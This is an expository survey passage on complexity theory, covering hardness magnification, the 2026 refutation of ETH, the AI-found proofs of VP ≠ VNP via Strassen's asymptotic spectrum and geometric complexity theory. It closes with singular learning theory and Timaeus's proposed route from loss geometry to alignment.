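In 2018 Igor Oliveira and Rahul Santhanam named another indirect route *hardness magnification*. Its theorems show that, for certain problems, a lower bound only slightly above linear would imply that NP has no polynomial-size circuits.

One such problem is to decide whether a circuit with at most N^β gates can compute a function, given an N-bit table of all the function's outputs. Here β is a small constant, and either answer is acceptable in borderline cases. Suppose that NP had polynomial-size circuits. Then a circuit could solve the problem by encoding the table so that differences become easy to detect, sampling a small number of entries, and checking whether any small circuit fits the sample. The check is an NP question about a short input, so it would take far fewer than N gates, and the whole procedure would take barely more than N. Proving that the problem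 needs N^1.01 gates, however small β is, would therefore show that NP does not have polynomial-size circuits.

The required bounds seemed within reach, because researchers had already proved bounds of about the right size for other problems on some restricted types of circuit. But in 2020 Lijie Chen and five colleagues described a *locality barrier*. The procedure above consists of simple steps and a few components that each read only a short string. If these components are added to the circuits as gates, the problem has small circuits whether or not NP does. Chen and colleagues found that many existing lower-bound proofs still work when circuits have such gates. If those proofs worked for this problem, they would show that it has no small circuits even with the added gates, which is false. They therefore cannot supply the missing bound.

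Magnification had a connecting theorem that would give P ≠ NP if its hypothesis were proved. Unlike Williams, researchers working on magnification had no existing tools that could prove that hypothesis.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), that solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. Researchers used it to derive lower bounds for many other problems. In late October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it, with Lean proofs. For clauses of any fixed length, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time as

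2^(O(n log log n/√log n)),

multiplied by a power of the formula's size. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so the algorithm eventually beats 2^(cn) for every c. It counts the satisfying assignments as well as deciding whether there are any. The provenance statement for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. A month later, as Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary proof of 18 pages.

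These algorithms have no practical use so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. The algorithm also yields nothing new for NP problems such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

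Lower bounds that assumed ETH have lost their justification, although most of them may still be true. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to a hypothesis from 1990, which they show is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms are not fast enough to refute it. Many of the old results still hold under this hypothesis, with slightly weaker exponents. For example, for 3-SAT formulas that one can draw in the plane without crossings, ETH ruled out 2^(o(√n)) steps, where o(√n) is anything that grows more slowly than √n, while the older hypothesis rules out 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) steps.

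The refutation helps Williams's method, which needs fast algorithms. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (Wu and Wang, 2026) credits OpenAI with a new lower bound for *E^NP*, the class of problems solvable in 2^(O(n)) steps with access to an NP oracle. The hard problem is to output a chosen bit of the first satisfying assignment of the huge formula in step 2. Small circuits for this problem would themselves describe the assignment, so step 3 is unnecessary.

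Suppose that W has s gates. Giving each gate its own variable turns V into a 3-SAT formula with O(s + n) variables and clauses. For formulas with so few clauses, counting takes 2^(O(s/√log s)) steps. If s is at most cn√log n, the square roots nearly cancel, and the exponent is at most a constant times cn. Choosing c small enough brings the total running time below 2^(n/2), which contradicts the hierarchy theorem. Some problem in E^NP therefore needs at least a constant times m√log m gates for infinitely many input lengths m.

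Wu and Wang extend this to circuits whose AND and OR gates can have any number of inputs, with a bound smaller by a factor of log log m. The gain over a linear bound is slight, since √(log₂ m) is only about 4.5 when m is a million. But this bound applies to circuits with any number of layers, unlike the ACC⁰ results. The belief that 3-SAT was hard had been an obstacle to proving this lower bound.

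Chukhin proves a lower bound directly, without any hypothesis, for a problem whose earlier lower bounds relied on SETH, a stronger version of ETH. The problem is to choose one vector of zeros and ones from each of k lists of n vectors so that, in every position, at least one chosen vector has a zero. Circuits with a fixed number of layers need at least n^(k−ε) gates to solve it, which is close to the number needed to try every choice. The bound holds even when the vectors are only as long as some power of log n. Direct proofs are still productive for weak circuits, where the barriers rule out fewer methods.

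### How near a proof of P ≠ NP is

Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after ETH was refuted. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) raised it to 96% when Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Both proofs end with a diagonalisation, which he thinks should let them avoid the natural proofs barrier.

Aaronson's view of how soon a proof might come changed much more. On 24 November OpenAI posted its lower bound for matrix multiplication and another showing that the Fourier transform needs about N√log N gates when the gates perform linear operations. The next day, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he now felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. He had never expected proving any lower bound above n² for matrix multiplication to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

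Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". He wrote in October that none of OpenAI's 722 new manuscripts brought a proof closer, and the November results did not change his view. In Computational Complexity he argues that nobody has a good approach because nobody understands computation well enough. A proof would have to show, for instance, that no choice of weights lets an efficient neural network find large groups of mutual friends. He compares using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon. A reader replied that people could once have said the same about the problem of finding the densest way to pack spheres, where a proof also had to rule out infinitely many possibilities.

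Aaronson relies mainly on how many hard problems have recently been solved, and Fortnow on the lack of a method for this one. The circuit results support Fortnow about the lack of a method. The lower bounds that impressed Aaronson are for arithmetic circuits. For unrestricted Boolean circuits, the new bound is only m√log m, and it is for a class that probably extends far beyond NP. But the lack of a visible method is weak evidence about when a problem will be solved. Specialists saw no way to prove modularity while Wiles was already working on it, and Tao thought the Riemann hypothesis was beyond AI five weeks before its proof.

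## Geometric complexity theory and the proof that VP ≠ VNP

In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, a polynomial that differs from the determinant only in its signs. The conjecture is an algebraic version of P ≠ NP. In 2001 Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni proposed an indirect route to a proof, called *geometric complexity theory*, which connects the conjecture to algebraic geometry and the theory of symmetry. Anthropic and OpenAI both proved the conjecture on 23 November 2026, without using geometric complexity theory.

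### The determinant and the permanent

To compute either polynomial for an n-by-n matrix, choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, and multiply the chosen entries. Do this in all n! possible ways and add up the products. In the permanent every product has a plus sign, while in the determinant half of them have a minus sign. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d),

determinant = ad − bc and permanent = ad + bc.

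The minus signs make the determinant easy to compute. Adding a multiple of one row to another does not change it, so one can clear the entries below the diagonal and then multiply the diagonal entries. This takes about n³ steps. The same operation changes the permanent, and the best known methods for computing it take about 2ⁿ steps. For a 100-by-100 matrix, that is a million steps for the determinant and more than 10³⁰ for the permanent.

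Suppose each row of a matrix stands for a worker and each column for a job, and an entry is 1 if that worker can do that job and 0 otherwise. The permanent is then the number of ways to give every worker a different job. Valiant proved that computing the permanent of such a matrix is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) recounts.

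### VP, VNP and Valiant's conjecture

An *algebraic circuit* computes a polynomial from variables and constants by repeated addition and multiplication, and it can reuse earlier results any number of times. A family of polynomials, one for each n, is in *VP* if the number of variables, the degree and the size of the smallest circuit all grow no faster than some fixed power of n. The determinant is in VP because an efficient algorithm computes it without division.

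*VNP* is the counterpart of NP. Its polynomials have the form

f(x) = Σ g(x, e),

where g is in VP and e runs over all strings of zeros and ones of a certain length, which is at most a power of n. Each term is easy to compute, but there can be exponentially many of them. Herbert Ryser's formula of 1963 puts the permanent in this form. For a 2-by-2 matrix it is

ad + bc = (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd.

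Each term on the right comes from a set of columns. The term for both columns is the product of the row sums, and the term for a single column is minus the product of its entries. For an n-by-n matrix, the formula has 2ⁿ − 1 such terms, one for each non-empty set of columns.

Valiant proved that the permanent is *complete* for VNP, meaning that every polynomial in VNP is the permanent of some matrix of variables and constants whose size is at most a power of n. If the permanent were in VP, all of VNP would be too, so VP ≠ VNP is equivalent to the permanent having no polynomial-size circuits. The one exception is arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, where the permanent equals the determinant because plus and minus signs mean the same thing.

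The determinant has a similar role for a smaller class. *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory* (2024) explains that Valiant first modelled computation with formulas, which cannot reuse earlier results, and proved the determinant complete for a class meant to capture feasible computation in that model. According to *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026), nobody knows whether the determinant is complete for VP.

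### Writing a permanent as a determinant

Changing the sign of b turns the 2-by-2 determinant, ad − bc, into the permanent, ad + bc. In 1913 George Pólya asked whether sign changes could do the same for larger matrices, and Gábor Szegő showed that they cannot.

The determinant of a 3-by-3 matrix has three products with a plus sign, which together use each of the nine entries exactly once. The three products with a minus sign also use each entry once. Suppose that changing the signs of some entries turned the determinant into the permanent. Each plus product would have to contain an even number of changed entries, so the total number of changes would be even. Each minus product would have to contain an odd number, so the total would be a sum of three odd numbers, which is odd. The total cannot be both even and odd, so no choice of sign changes turns the determinant into the permanent.

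The n-by-n permanent can be written as the determinant of a larger matrix. In 2011 Bruno Grenet described a matrix of size 2ⁿ − 1 whose determinant is the permanent, up to sign. Its rows and columns correspond to the sets of columns of the original matrix, with the empty set and the full set treated as one. If S contains i − 1 columns and j is not among them, Grenet puts the original entry from row i and column j in row S and column S ∪ {j}. He puts ones on the diagonal, except at the merged set, and zeros everywhere else. Each non-zero product in the determinant corresponds to a path from the empty set to the full set that adds one column at a time. Such a path picks one entry from each row and column of the original matrix, as a product in the permanent does. All the paths have the same length, so all the products have the same sign.

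For n = 3 this gives a 7-by-7 matrix, and no smaller one works. The smallest size is called the *determinantal complexity* of the permanent. If it grew no faster than a power of n, the permanent would be in VP, since determinants have small circuits. A proof that VP ≠ VNP would therefore also show that the determinantal complexity grows faster than any power of n.

The best lower bound before 2026 was n²/2, which *The Algebraic Cost of a Boolean Sum* (2025) still listed as the record. Thierry Mignon and Nicolas Ressayre proved it in 2004 by arranging each polynomial's second derivatives in a square matrix. If the n-by-n permanent can be written as an m-by-m determinant, the rank of the permanent's matrix at any point is at most the rank of the determinant's matrix at the corresponding point. Wherever the determinant is zero, its matrix has rank at most 2m. Mignon and Ressayre found a point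 where the permanent is zero and its matrix has rank n², so n² ≤ 2m. For n = 100, the determinant must have size at least 5,000, while Grenet's construction has size 2¹⁰⁰ − 1.

Researchers knew even less about circuits. A circuit for the permanent must read all n² entries, which gives a lower bound of about n² on its size. In August 2026 OpenAI raised this bound only to about n² log log n, and Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, called it the most exciting of a group of new AI results. Researchers made more progress on circuits with a fixed number of layers. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* uses earlier work to show that no such circuits of polynomial size compute the permanent.

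### The translation into geometry

Mulmuley and Sohoni studied what happens to a polynomial when one replaces each variable with a linear combination of the variables. The *orbit* of a polynomial is the set of polynomials that invertible substitutions of this kind can produce from it. Its *orbit closure* also includes the limits of those polynomials.

For example, the orbit of x³ + y³ consists of sums of two cubes. The polynomial x²y is not a sum of two cubes, but

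((x + εy)³ − x³)/(3ε) = x²y + εxy² + ε²y³/3.

The left side is a sum of two cubes for every non-zero ε, since every complex constant has a cube root and can be moved inside the cube. The right side approaches x²y as ε goes to 0, so x²y is in the orbit closure, although it is not in the orbit. Mulmuley and Sohoni used closures because polynomial equations in the coefficients describe them exactly, which makes them well suited to algebraic geometry.

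The n-by-n permanent has degree n and the m-by-m determinant has degree m. Linear substitutions do not change the degree, so Mulmuley and Sohoni multiplied the permanent by x^(m−n), where x is an extra variable. If the permanent is an m-by-m determinant, this *padded permanent* is in the determinant's orbit closure. Showing that the padded permanent is outside the orbit closure would therefore prove that the permanent is not an m-by-m determinant.

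They conjectured that it does whenever m is at most a fixed power of n and n is large enough. This is stronger than saying that no determinant of that size equals the permanent, because it also rules out approximating the permanent arbitrarily closely by such determinants. Joseph Landsberg, Laurent Manivel and Ressayre later proved that the bound n²/2 still holds when limits of determinants are allowed, as *Determinant boundaries and gaps in determinantal complexity* (2026) notes.

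### Obstructions

One can show that a polynomial lies outside an orbit closure by finding a function of the coefficients that is zero everywhere on the closure but not at that polynomial. For example, among the quadratics ax² + bxy + cy², the orbit closure of x² consists of the perfect squares, for which b² − 4ac = 0. For xy, b² − 4ac = 1, so xy lies outside the closure.

Finding such a function for the determinant is much harder, so Mulmuley and Sohoni proposed using symmetry to show that one exists. Substitutions change the coefficients, so they also act on functions of the coefficients. These functions split into *irreducible representations*, which are sets of functions that substitutions mix only with each other and that cannot be split further in this way.

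In the example, the quadratic functions of a, b and c are combinations of a², ab, ac, b², bc and c², so they form a six-dimensional space. A substitution only multiplies b² − 4ac by a number, so this function spans a one-dimensional representation. The other five dimensions form a second representation. On perfect squares, b² − 4ac is zero, so only the five-dimensional representation remains. On the orbit closure of xy, which contains every quadratic, both remain. If xy were in the orbit closure of x², every type of representation that appears on the closure of xy would also appear on the closure of x². The one-dimensional type does not, so xy is not in the orbit closure of x². The proof uses only the two lists of types, not the formula b² − 4ac.

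One counts how many copies of each type are left on the orbit closures of the determinant and the padded permanent. If the padded permanent were in the determinant's orbit closure, its count could not be higher than the determinant's for any type. A type for which the padded permanent's count is higher is an *obstruction*, and it proves that the permanent is not an m-by-m determinant. In the simplest case, an *occurrence obstruction*, the determinant's count is zero. Mulmuley and Sohoni conjectured that occurrence obstructions exist whenever m is at most a fixed power of n and n is large enough.

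They had reason to expect symmetry to help, because the determinant and the permanent are each determined, up to a constant factor, by their degree and their symmetries. The determinant is the only polynomial of its degree that stays the same when the matrix is multiplied on either side by a matrix of determinant 1. The permanent is the only polynomial of its degree that stays the same when the rows or columns are reordered, and when the rows or columns are multiplied by numbers whose product is 1.

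Mulmuley argued that this also avoids the natural proofs barrier, which applies only to properties that a sizeable share of all functions have. Most polynomials have hardly any symmetries, so a proof that depends on the permanent's symmetries would not extend to them. This argument removes a reason to think the route must fail, but it is not evidence that obstructions exist or can be found. The barrier may also matter less here because it depends on pseudorandom functions, and there is weaker evidence that suitable algebraic versions exist.

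In a 2009 survey of the P versus NP problem, Lance Fortnow reported that Mulmuley thought the geometric complexity theory programme would take about 100 years, if it worked at all.

### The theorem of 2016

In 2016 Peter Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova proved that occurrence obstructions cannot prove the conjecture, which requires the permanent's determinantal complexity to grow faster than every power of n. If m is at least n²⁵, every type of representation that occurs for the padded permanent also occurs for the m-by-m determinant. Occurrence obstructions therefore cannot show that the determinantal complexity is larger than n²⁵.

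The problem comes from the padding. When m is much larger than n, most of the padded permanent's degree comes from the factor x^(m−n), which greatly restricts the types that can occur. Determinants of that size can also express many simple polynomials, such as padded sums of powers. Bürgisser, Ikenmeyer and Panova showed that these polynomials are enough to make every type the padding permits occur for the determinant.

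Their theorem does not rule out *multiplicity obstructions*, where the determinant's count is positive but smaller than the permanent's. In 2019 Julian Dörfler, Ikenmeyer and Panova used products of linear expressions and sums of powers to give small examples in which multiplicity obstructions separate two sets of polynomials and occurrence obstructions provably cannot. But finding a multiplicity obstruction means comparing two numbers that are hard to compute. Ikenmeyer, Mulmuley and Michael Walter proved that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a closely related number, called a Kronecker coefficient, is zero.

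The programme produced results on other problems. In 2013 Bürgisser and Ikenmeyer used occurrence obstructions to show that multiplying two q-by-q matrices needs at least 3q²/2 − 2 multiplications, even if the product only has to be approximated arbitrarily closely. The bound was slightly weaker than one from the 1980s, but it showed that occurrence obstructions could prove a nontrivial lower bound. Mulmuley also connected orbit closures with the problem of testing whether a circuit computes the zero polynomial, and later work on that connection led to new algorithms.

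By 2016, geometric complexity theory had a theorem connecting it to the original problem, but the type of obstruction its researchers had hoped to use had been ruled out. The program's best bound for the permanent was still n²/2, which Mignon and Ressayre had obtained by direct calculation. Both facts suggested that a proof would take a long time, but neither showed that multiplicity obstructions would fail.

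### The two proofs of November 2026

Anthropic released its proof first, and OpenAI followed about four hours later, according to 张's (2026) report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. An internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. OpenAI's proof also has a Lean version.

Anthropic's theorem is that circuits for the n-by-n permanent need size at least

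2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c > 0. OpenAI's first bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. A day later OpenAI posted a stronger one, which Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, gives as an exponential in (log n)²/(log log n)², up to a constant factor.

Any fixed power nᵏ equals 2^(k log n), with logarithms to base 2. If c = 1, Anthropic's bound exceeds nᵏ once (log n)^(1/3) exceeds k. For n³, this happens when n passes 2²⁷, or about 134 million. The table gives each bound as a power of n, again with all constants set to 1 and exponentials in base 2.

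| n | Anthropic, 23 November | OpenAI, 23 November | OpenAI, 24 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2²⁷ | n³ | n^2.3 | n^1.2 |
| 2^1,000 | n¹⁰ | n^5.6 | n^10.1 |
| 2^1,000,000 | n¹⁰⁰ | n^31.6 | n^2,517 |

The powers keep growing, so all three bounds eventually exceed every polynomial. But the powers grow very slowly, and the bounds are far below the roughly 2ⁿ steps that the best algorithms take.

The theorem also answers the question about determinants, which was the first question geometric complexity theory was meant to answer. An m-by-m determinant has a circuit whose size is a power of m, so if it equals the permanent, that power of m must be at least Anthropic's bound. As Aaronson points out, m must therefore be at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)), with a different constant c.

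According to Fortnow's outline in Computational Complexity, Anthropic's proof uses a variant of Volker Strassen's *asymptotic spectrum*, a theory about matrix multiplication, to split the problem into two cases. It handles one with a rank argument, which arranges information about a polynomial in a matrix and shows that the matrix's rank is too high for the polynomial to have a small circuit. It handles the other with a diagonalisation. The proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry. Aaronson thinks that OpenAI's proof works in a similar way, and describes both as a difficult "compression" step followed by a diagonalisation.

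### Strassen's asymptotic spectrum

Strassen developed his theory between 1986 and 1991 to find the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω. This is the number for which multiplying two q-by-q matrices takes roughly q^ω steps. One can represent the task by a *tensor*, an array of numbers with three or more indices. It records the coefficients of

Σ AᵢⱼBⱼₖCₖᵢ,

where i, j and k each run from 1 to q. The *rank* of a tensor is the smallest number of simple products that add up to it. For matrix multiplication, the rank is the number of multiplications needed.

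Strassen compared large powers of tensors, where small irregularities disappear. A *spectral point* assigns a number to every tensor, subject to four rules. Multiplying tensors multiplies their numbers, and placing tensors side by side as separate blocks adds their numbers. Linear changes of the separate indices never increase the number. The tensor with r ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere gets the number r. Every tensor of rank r comes from this diagonal tensor by linear changes, so its number is at most r. Each spectral point therefore gives a lower bound on rank. Strassen's duality theorem shows that the best of these bounds is exact for large powers. *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected* (2026) explains that this turns finding ω, which is naturally a minimisation problem, into a maximisation problem.

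Useful spectral points were hard to find. The familiar ones are the ranks of the tensor when it is treated as an ordinary matrix. For matrix multiplication this rank is q², so ω is at least 2, which was already obvious because the product has q² entries.

On 24 November OpenAI constructed spectral points from geometry. Zhou calls the logarithms of the numbers that a spectral point assigns "prices". The construction places the three matrices A, B and C at points in a space. The price of an index that two matrices share is the distance between them, and an index that all three share has its own price. Matrix multiplication has one shared index for each pair of matrices, so its exponent is at least the sum of the three distances divided by the price of an index shared by all three.

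If A and B are at one end of a segment of length 1 and C is at the other, the distances are 0, 1 and 1. An index shared by all three costs 1. The bound is 2/1 = 2, the same as before. But suppose that the matrices are at the tips of three arms of length 1 that meet at a centre, where the only way from one tip to another is through the centre. Each distance is then 2, so the total is 6. An index shared by all three costs 8/3, which gives

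6 ÷ (8/3) = 9/4.

OpenAI had already found a method with exponent 9/4 in October, so ω is exactly 9/4. Strassen had conjectured that, for a large class of tensors including the one for matrix multiplication, large powers have the smallest possible rank, which would have made ω equal to 2. His theory helped disprove that conjecture.

### From tensors to circuits

Tensor rank does not measure circuit size, because a circuit can reuse intermediate results. Zhou gives another proof of VP ≠ VNP that shows how to use the geometry despite this.

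The matrix multiplication sum above generalizes from three tables of variables to k. Each pair of tables shares an index with q possible values, so each entry has k − 1 indices and there are kq^(k−1) variables in total. Each choice of values for all the indices picks out one entry from every table. The polynomial is the sum, over all such choices, of the product of these k entries. It is in VNP because it is a sum of many simple products.

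A small circuit would express this polynomial as a sum of a limited number of terms. For each term, the tables can be divided into two groups, each containing roughly a third to two-thirds of them, so that a matrix with one group as its rows and the other as its columns has low rank. The division can differ from term to term, so computing the rank of the whole polynomial for a single division is not enough. The proof instead uses weights based on distances, which provide a measure that works for all the divisions at once.

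If q = 2ʷ and N is the number of variables, then log N is roughly wk. By Zhou's estimate, when w is large enough compared with √log k, the circuit has size at least 2^(c·w·k^(3/2)) for some constant c > 0. This is roughly N^(c√k), and because k can be arbitrarily large, the size grows faster than any fixed power of N. Except over fields where 1 + 1 = 0, the permanent is complete for VNP, so it also needs circuits of more than polynomial size.

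Zhou's proof bounds the circuit size directly, without diagonalisation. Aaronson suggests that diagonalisation lets the original proofs avoid the natural proofs barrier. If so, either Zhou's proof avoids the barrier in some other way or the barrier does not apply to algebraic circuits.

### A bypassed route and a borrowed tool

New proofs bypassed geometric complexity theory 25 years after it began, at least for its first question. Deligne similarly bypassed Grothendieck's standard conjectures, but he still relied on the étale cohomology that Grothendieck's school had built. Fortnow and Aaronson find no comparable reliance on geometric complexity theory in the new proofs.

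Aaronson calls the new proofs a more direct route, but they used a theory from outside the problem. Strassen built the asymptotic spectrum to study matrix multiplication, and for decades nobody had used it even to prove that ω is greater than 2. Within two days in November 2026, a variant of it helped to prove VP ≠ VNP and the theory itself helped to settle ω. The case supports developing indirect tools, but also shows how hard it is to predict which problem a tool will help with.

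Strassen's duality theorem guarantees that if ω is greater than 2, some spectral point proves it, but obstructions came with no such guarantee. The padded permanent could lie outside the determinant's orbit closure even if every count were at least as large for the determinant, and then the search for an obstruction would never succeed. This difference fits Polya's preference for auxiliary problems that are equivalent to the original. Strassen's advantage applied only to matrix multiplication, however. As Zhou points out, the same maximum over spectral points does not give circuit size.

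Even an exact equivalence did not show how close the answer was. In a note on the use of AI, Zhou describes directing OpenAI's models, before the November proofs, to look for a spectral point showing that ω is greater than 2, but they did not find one. Zhou was looking for the right kind of object, and a theorem guaranteed that it existed if ω was greater than 2, but Zhou had no way to construct it. After OpenAI published its construction, the models quickly answered several of Zhou's earlier questions.

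Geometric complexity theory and Strassen's theory are also closely related. Strassen's work considers when one tensor is a limit of transformed copies of another, which amounts to asking whether it lies in the other's orbit closure. The new proofs bypassed Mulmuley and Sohoni's plan for using representations, but they kept at least one idea that the plan shares with Strassen's theory.

### What is left for the programme

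Mulmuley and Sohoni's stronger conjecture, which also covers limits, appears to follow from OpenAI's second bound. If the padded permanent were in the orbit closure of a determinant whose size m is at most a fixed power of n, then setting x = 1 would make the permanent a limit of m-by-m determinants, and therefore a limit of polynomials with small circuits. Zhou notes that OpenAI's bound of 24 November rules this out. As of June, *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent* (2026) still listed a related question as open. The question was whether, for versions of VP and VNP that restrict the constants, approximating everything in VNP efficiently would imply computing it efficiently.

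It is still unclear whether multiplicity obstructions exist for the permanent. Valiant's conjecture can now be proved without them, but they could explain it in terms of the symmetries of the permanent and the determinant. They might also give better lower bounds. The determinantal complexity of the permanent is now known to grow faster than any power of n, but the new lower bounds are still far below 2ⁿ − 1, the size of Grenet's matrix.

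The proofs do not settle every question about orbit closures. *Determinant boundaries and gaps in determinantal complexity* studies how much larger a determinant must be to equal a polynomial than to approximate it. *Burnside Problems for Matrix Semigroup Quotients with Applications to Border Complexity* (2026) constructs polynomials that can be approximated, but not computed, by programs of a given size that multiply a sequence of matrices. It also finds that when polynomials that are reducible to each other in a certain sense are grouped into classes, the determinant's orbit closure has finitely many classes and the permanent's has infinitely many.

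The programme's larger aim was to prove P ≠ NP. VP ≠ VNP does not imply this, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones. Many experts had seen the algebraic problem as a prerequisite, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Tom Gur of Cambridge called the new methods powerful but said their range still needs study, and Varun Kanade of Oxford said P versus NP will need new mathematics, as 张 reports. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity that he could not say what the result means for geometric complexity theory. Mulmuley estimated a century for the whole programme, so the proof of VP ≠ VNP does not show that he was wrong.

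## Singular learning theory: algebraic geometry applied to neural networks

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics that uses algebraic geometry to measure how complex a model is. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for models, including neural networks, that break the assumptions of classical statistics. Since 2023, Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and colleagues at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation, have used it to study what networks learn during training, hoping eventually to control it. Watanabe's main result is a theorem about Bayesian learning, and applying it to alignment takes several steps that nobody has proved.

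### Why counting parameters fails

A model with more parameters can usually fit its data better, so statisticians add a penalty for complexity when they compare models. The classical rule, the Bayesian information criterion, gives a model the score

nLₙ + (d/2) log n,

where n is the number of data points, Lₙ is the average loss at the best fit, and d is the number of parameters. Lower scores are better. The penalty assumes that different parameter settings make different predictions, and that the loss rises like a bowl in every direction around the best setting. Statisticians call such a model *regular*.

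Neural networks are not regular. The tiny network f(x) = abx has two weights, a and b. The settings a = 2, b = 3 and a = 1, b = 6 both give 6x, so they fit any data equally well. Large networks have many redundancies like this. For example, if later layers don't use a neuron's output, the weights leading into that neuron can take any value without changing the network's output. Half the number of parameters therefore overstates how complex the network is.

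### Watanabe's formula

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over all settings and gives more weight to those that fit the data, rather than picking a single best one. The probability that the model as a whole assigns to the data is the average, over the prior, of the probabilities that the individual settings assign to it. The *free energy* is minus the logarithm of this average.

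Let K(w) be the amount by which the expected loss at setting w exceeds the minimum. With n data points, w contributes roughly e^(−nK(w)) to the average, so settings where K is much larger than 1/n hardly matter. The free energy therefore depends on the volume of settings where K is below about 1/n. As ε shrinks, the volume where K < ε is proportional to

ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The number λ is the *learning coefficient*, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. Substituting ε = 1/n and taking logarithms suggests Watanabe's formula, which *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) states as

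Fₙ = nLₙ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that does not grow with n.

For a regular model λ is d/2 and m is 1, which gives the classical penalty. Other models can have a much smaller λ:

| Loss K | Size of the region where K < ε | λ | Half the number of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| a² + b² | πε | 1 | 1 |
| a²b² | 2ε^(1/2)(2 + log 1/ε) | 1/2 | 1 |

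The last row describes the network abx, with a and b between −1 and 1, when the correct output is always 0. The squared error is then proportional to a²b², so the loss is zero on the lines a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. For ε = 0.0001, the region of low loss has an area of about 0.22, compared with 0.0003 for a² + b². The extra logarithm means that m = 2. With a million data points, the regular model's penalty is 13.8, while the network's is 6.9 − 2.6 = 4.3.

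### Hironaka's theorem

In these examples one can measure the region directly. The settings that minimise a real network's loss form a much more complicated shape, with cusps and crossings in many dimensions, so it is not obvious that the volume follows such a simple law. Watanabe's proof that it does relies on *resolution of singularities*, a technique for simplifying such shapes. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that the technique always works for equations over the real and complex numbers, which is the case Watanabe needed.

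Hironaka's theorem provides new coordinates u₁, …, u_d in which, near any point, K is a product of even powers u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), apart from a factor that is never zero. The change of coordinates also multiplies volumes by a product of powers |u₁|^(h₁) ⋯ |u_d|^(h_d). Then λ is the smallest value of

(hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ)

over all the coordinates with kⱼ > 0 and all the points where K is zero. For a² + b², setting a = u and b = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and multiplies areas by |u|. So k = 1 and h = 1 for the coordinate u, and λ = 2/2 = 1, as in the table.

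λ and m can also be found from a zeta function, the integral of K(w)^z over the prior, which *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) describes. For a²b², with a and b between 0 and 1, it equals 1/(2z + 1)². This becomes infinite at z = −1/2, which gives λ = 1/2, and the exponent 2 gives m = 2. Geometers had already studied λ as the real log canonical threshold, though not much, according to *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010).

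Resolving singularities by hand is hard, so exact values of λ are known only for simple networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) credits Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe with the values for networks that have no nonlinear steps, and derives upper bounds for networks with three layers. In *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026), Graziani studied networks built from polynomials, at points where the set of functions the network can compute is singular. Graziani proves that at some of these points λ is half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the network's symmetries, although one would expect it to be lower.

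### How a Bayesian learner chooses between solutions

The formula also shows how a Bayesian learner trades accuracy against simplicity. Suppose one region of parameter space contains a simple solution with λ = 5, and another contains a solution with λ = 10 whose loss is lower by 0.01 per data point. The second has the lower free energy once 0.01n exceeds 5 log n, at about 4,200 data points. The switch is abrupt: ignoring the remainder terms, the simple solution is over 20,000 times as probable as the accurate one at 3,000 data points, but the accurate one is about 1,700 times as probable at 5,000.

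If two solutions have the same loss, learning favours the one with the smaller λ. This case matters most for alignment because a network that does what its developers intended and one that merely behaves well on the training data can have the same training loss, and they may differ only in how they generalise.

### The route to alignment

Timaeus wants to explain how training data produces a model's behaviour by way of the shape of the loss. Patterns in the data determine that shape, which influences what the network learns to compute, which in turn determines how it behaves in new situations. If researchers could measure the shape, they might see what a network has learned, or change the data so that it learns something else. The steps have very different support:

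| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A Bayesian learner prefers regions with low nLₙ + λ log n | Theorem, in the limit of large n |
| A small change in the data shifts the learner's average behaviour by an amount one can calculate from the original data | Theorem |
| Ordinary training finds solutions like those a Bayesian learner prefers | Assumption, with some experimental support |
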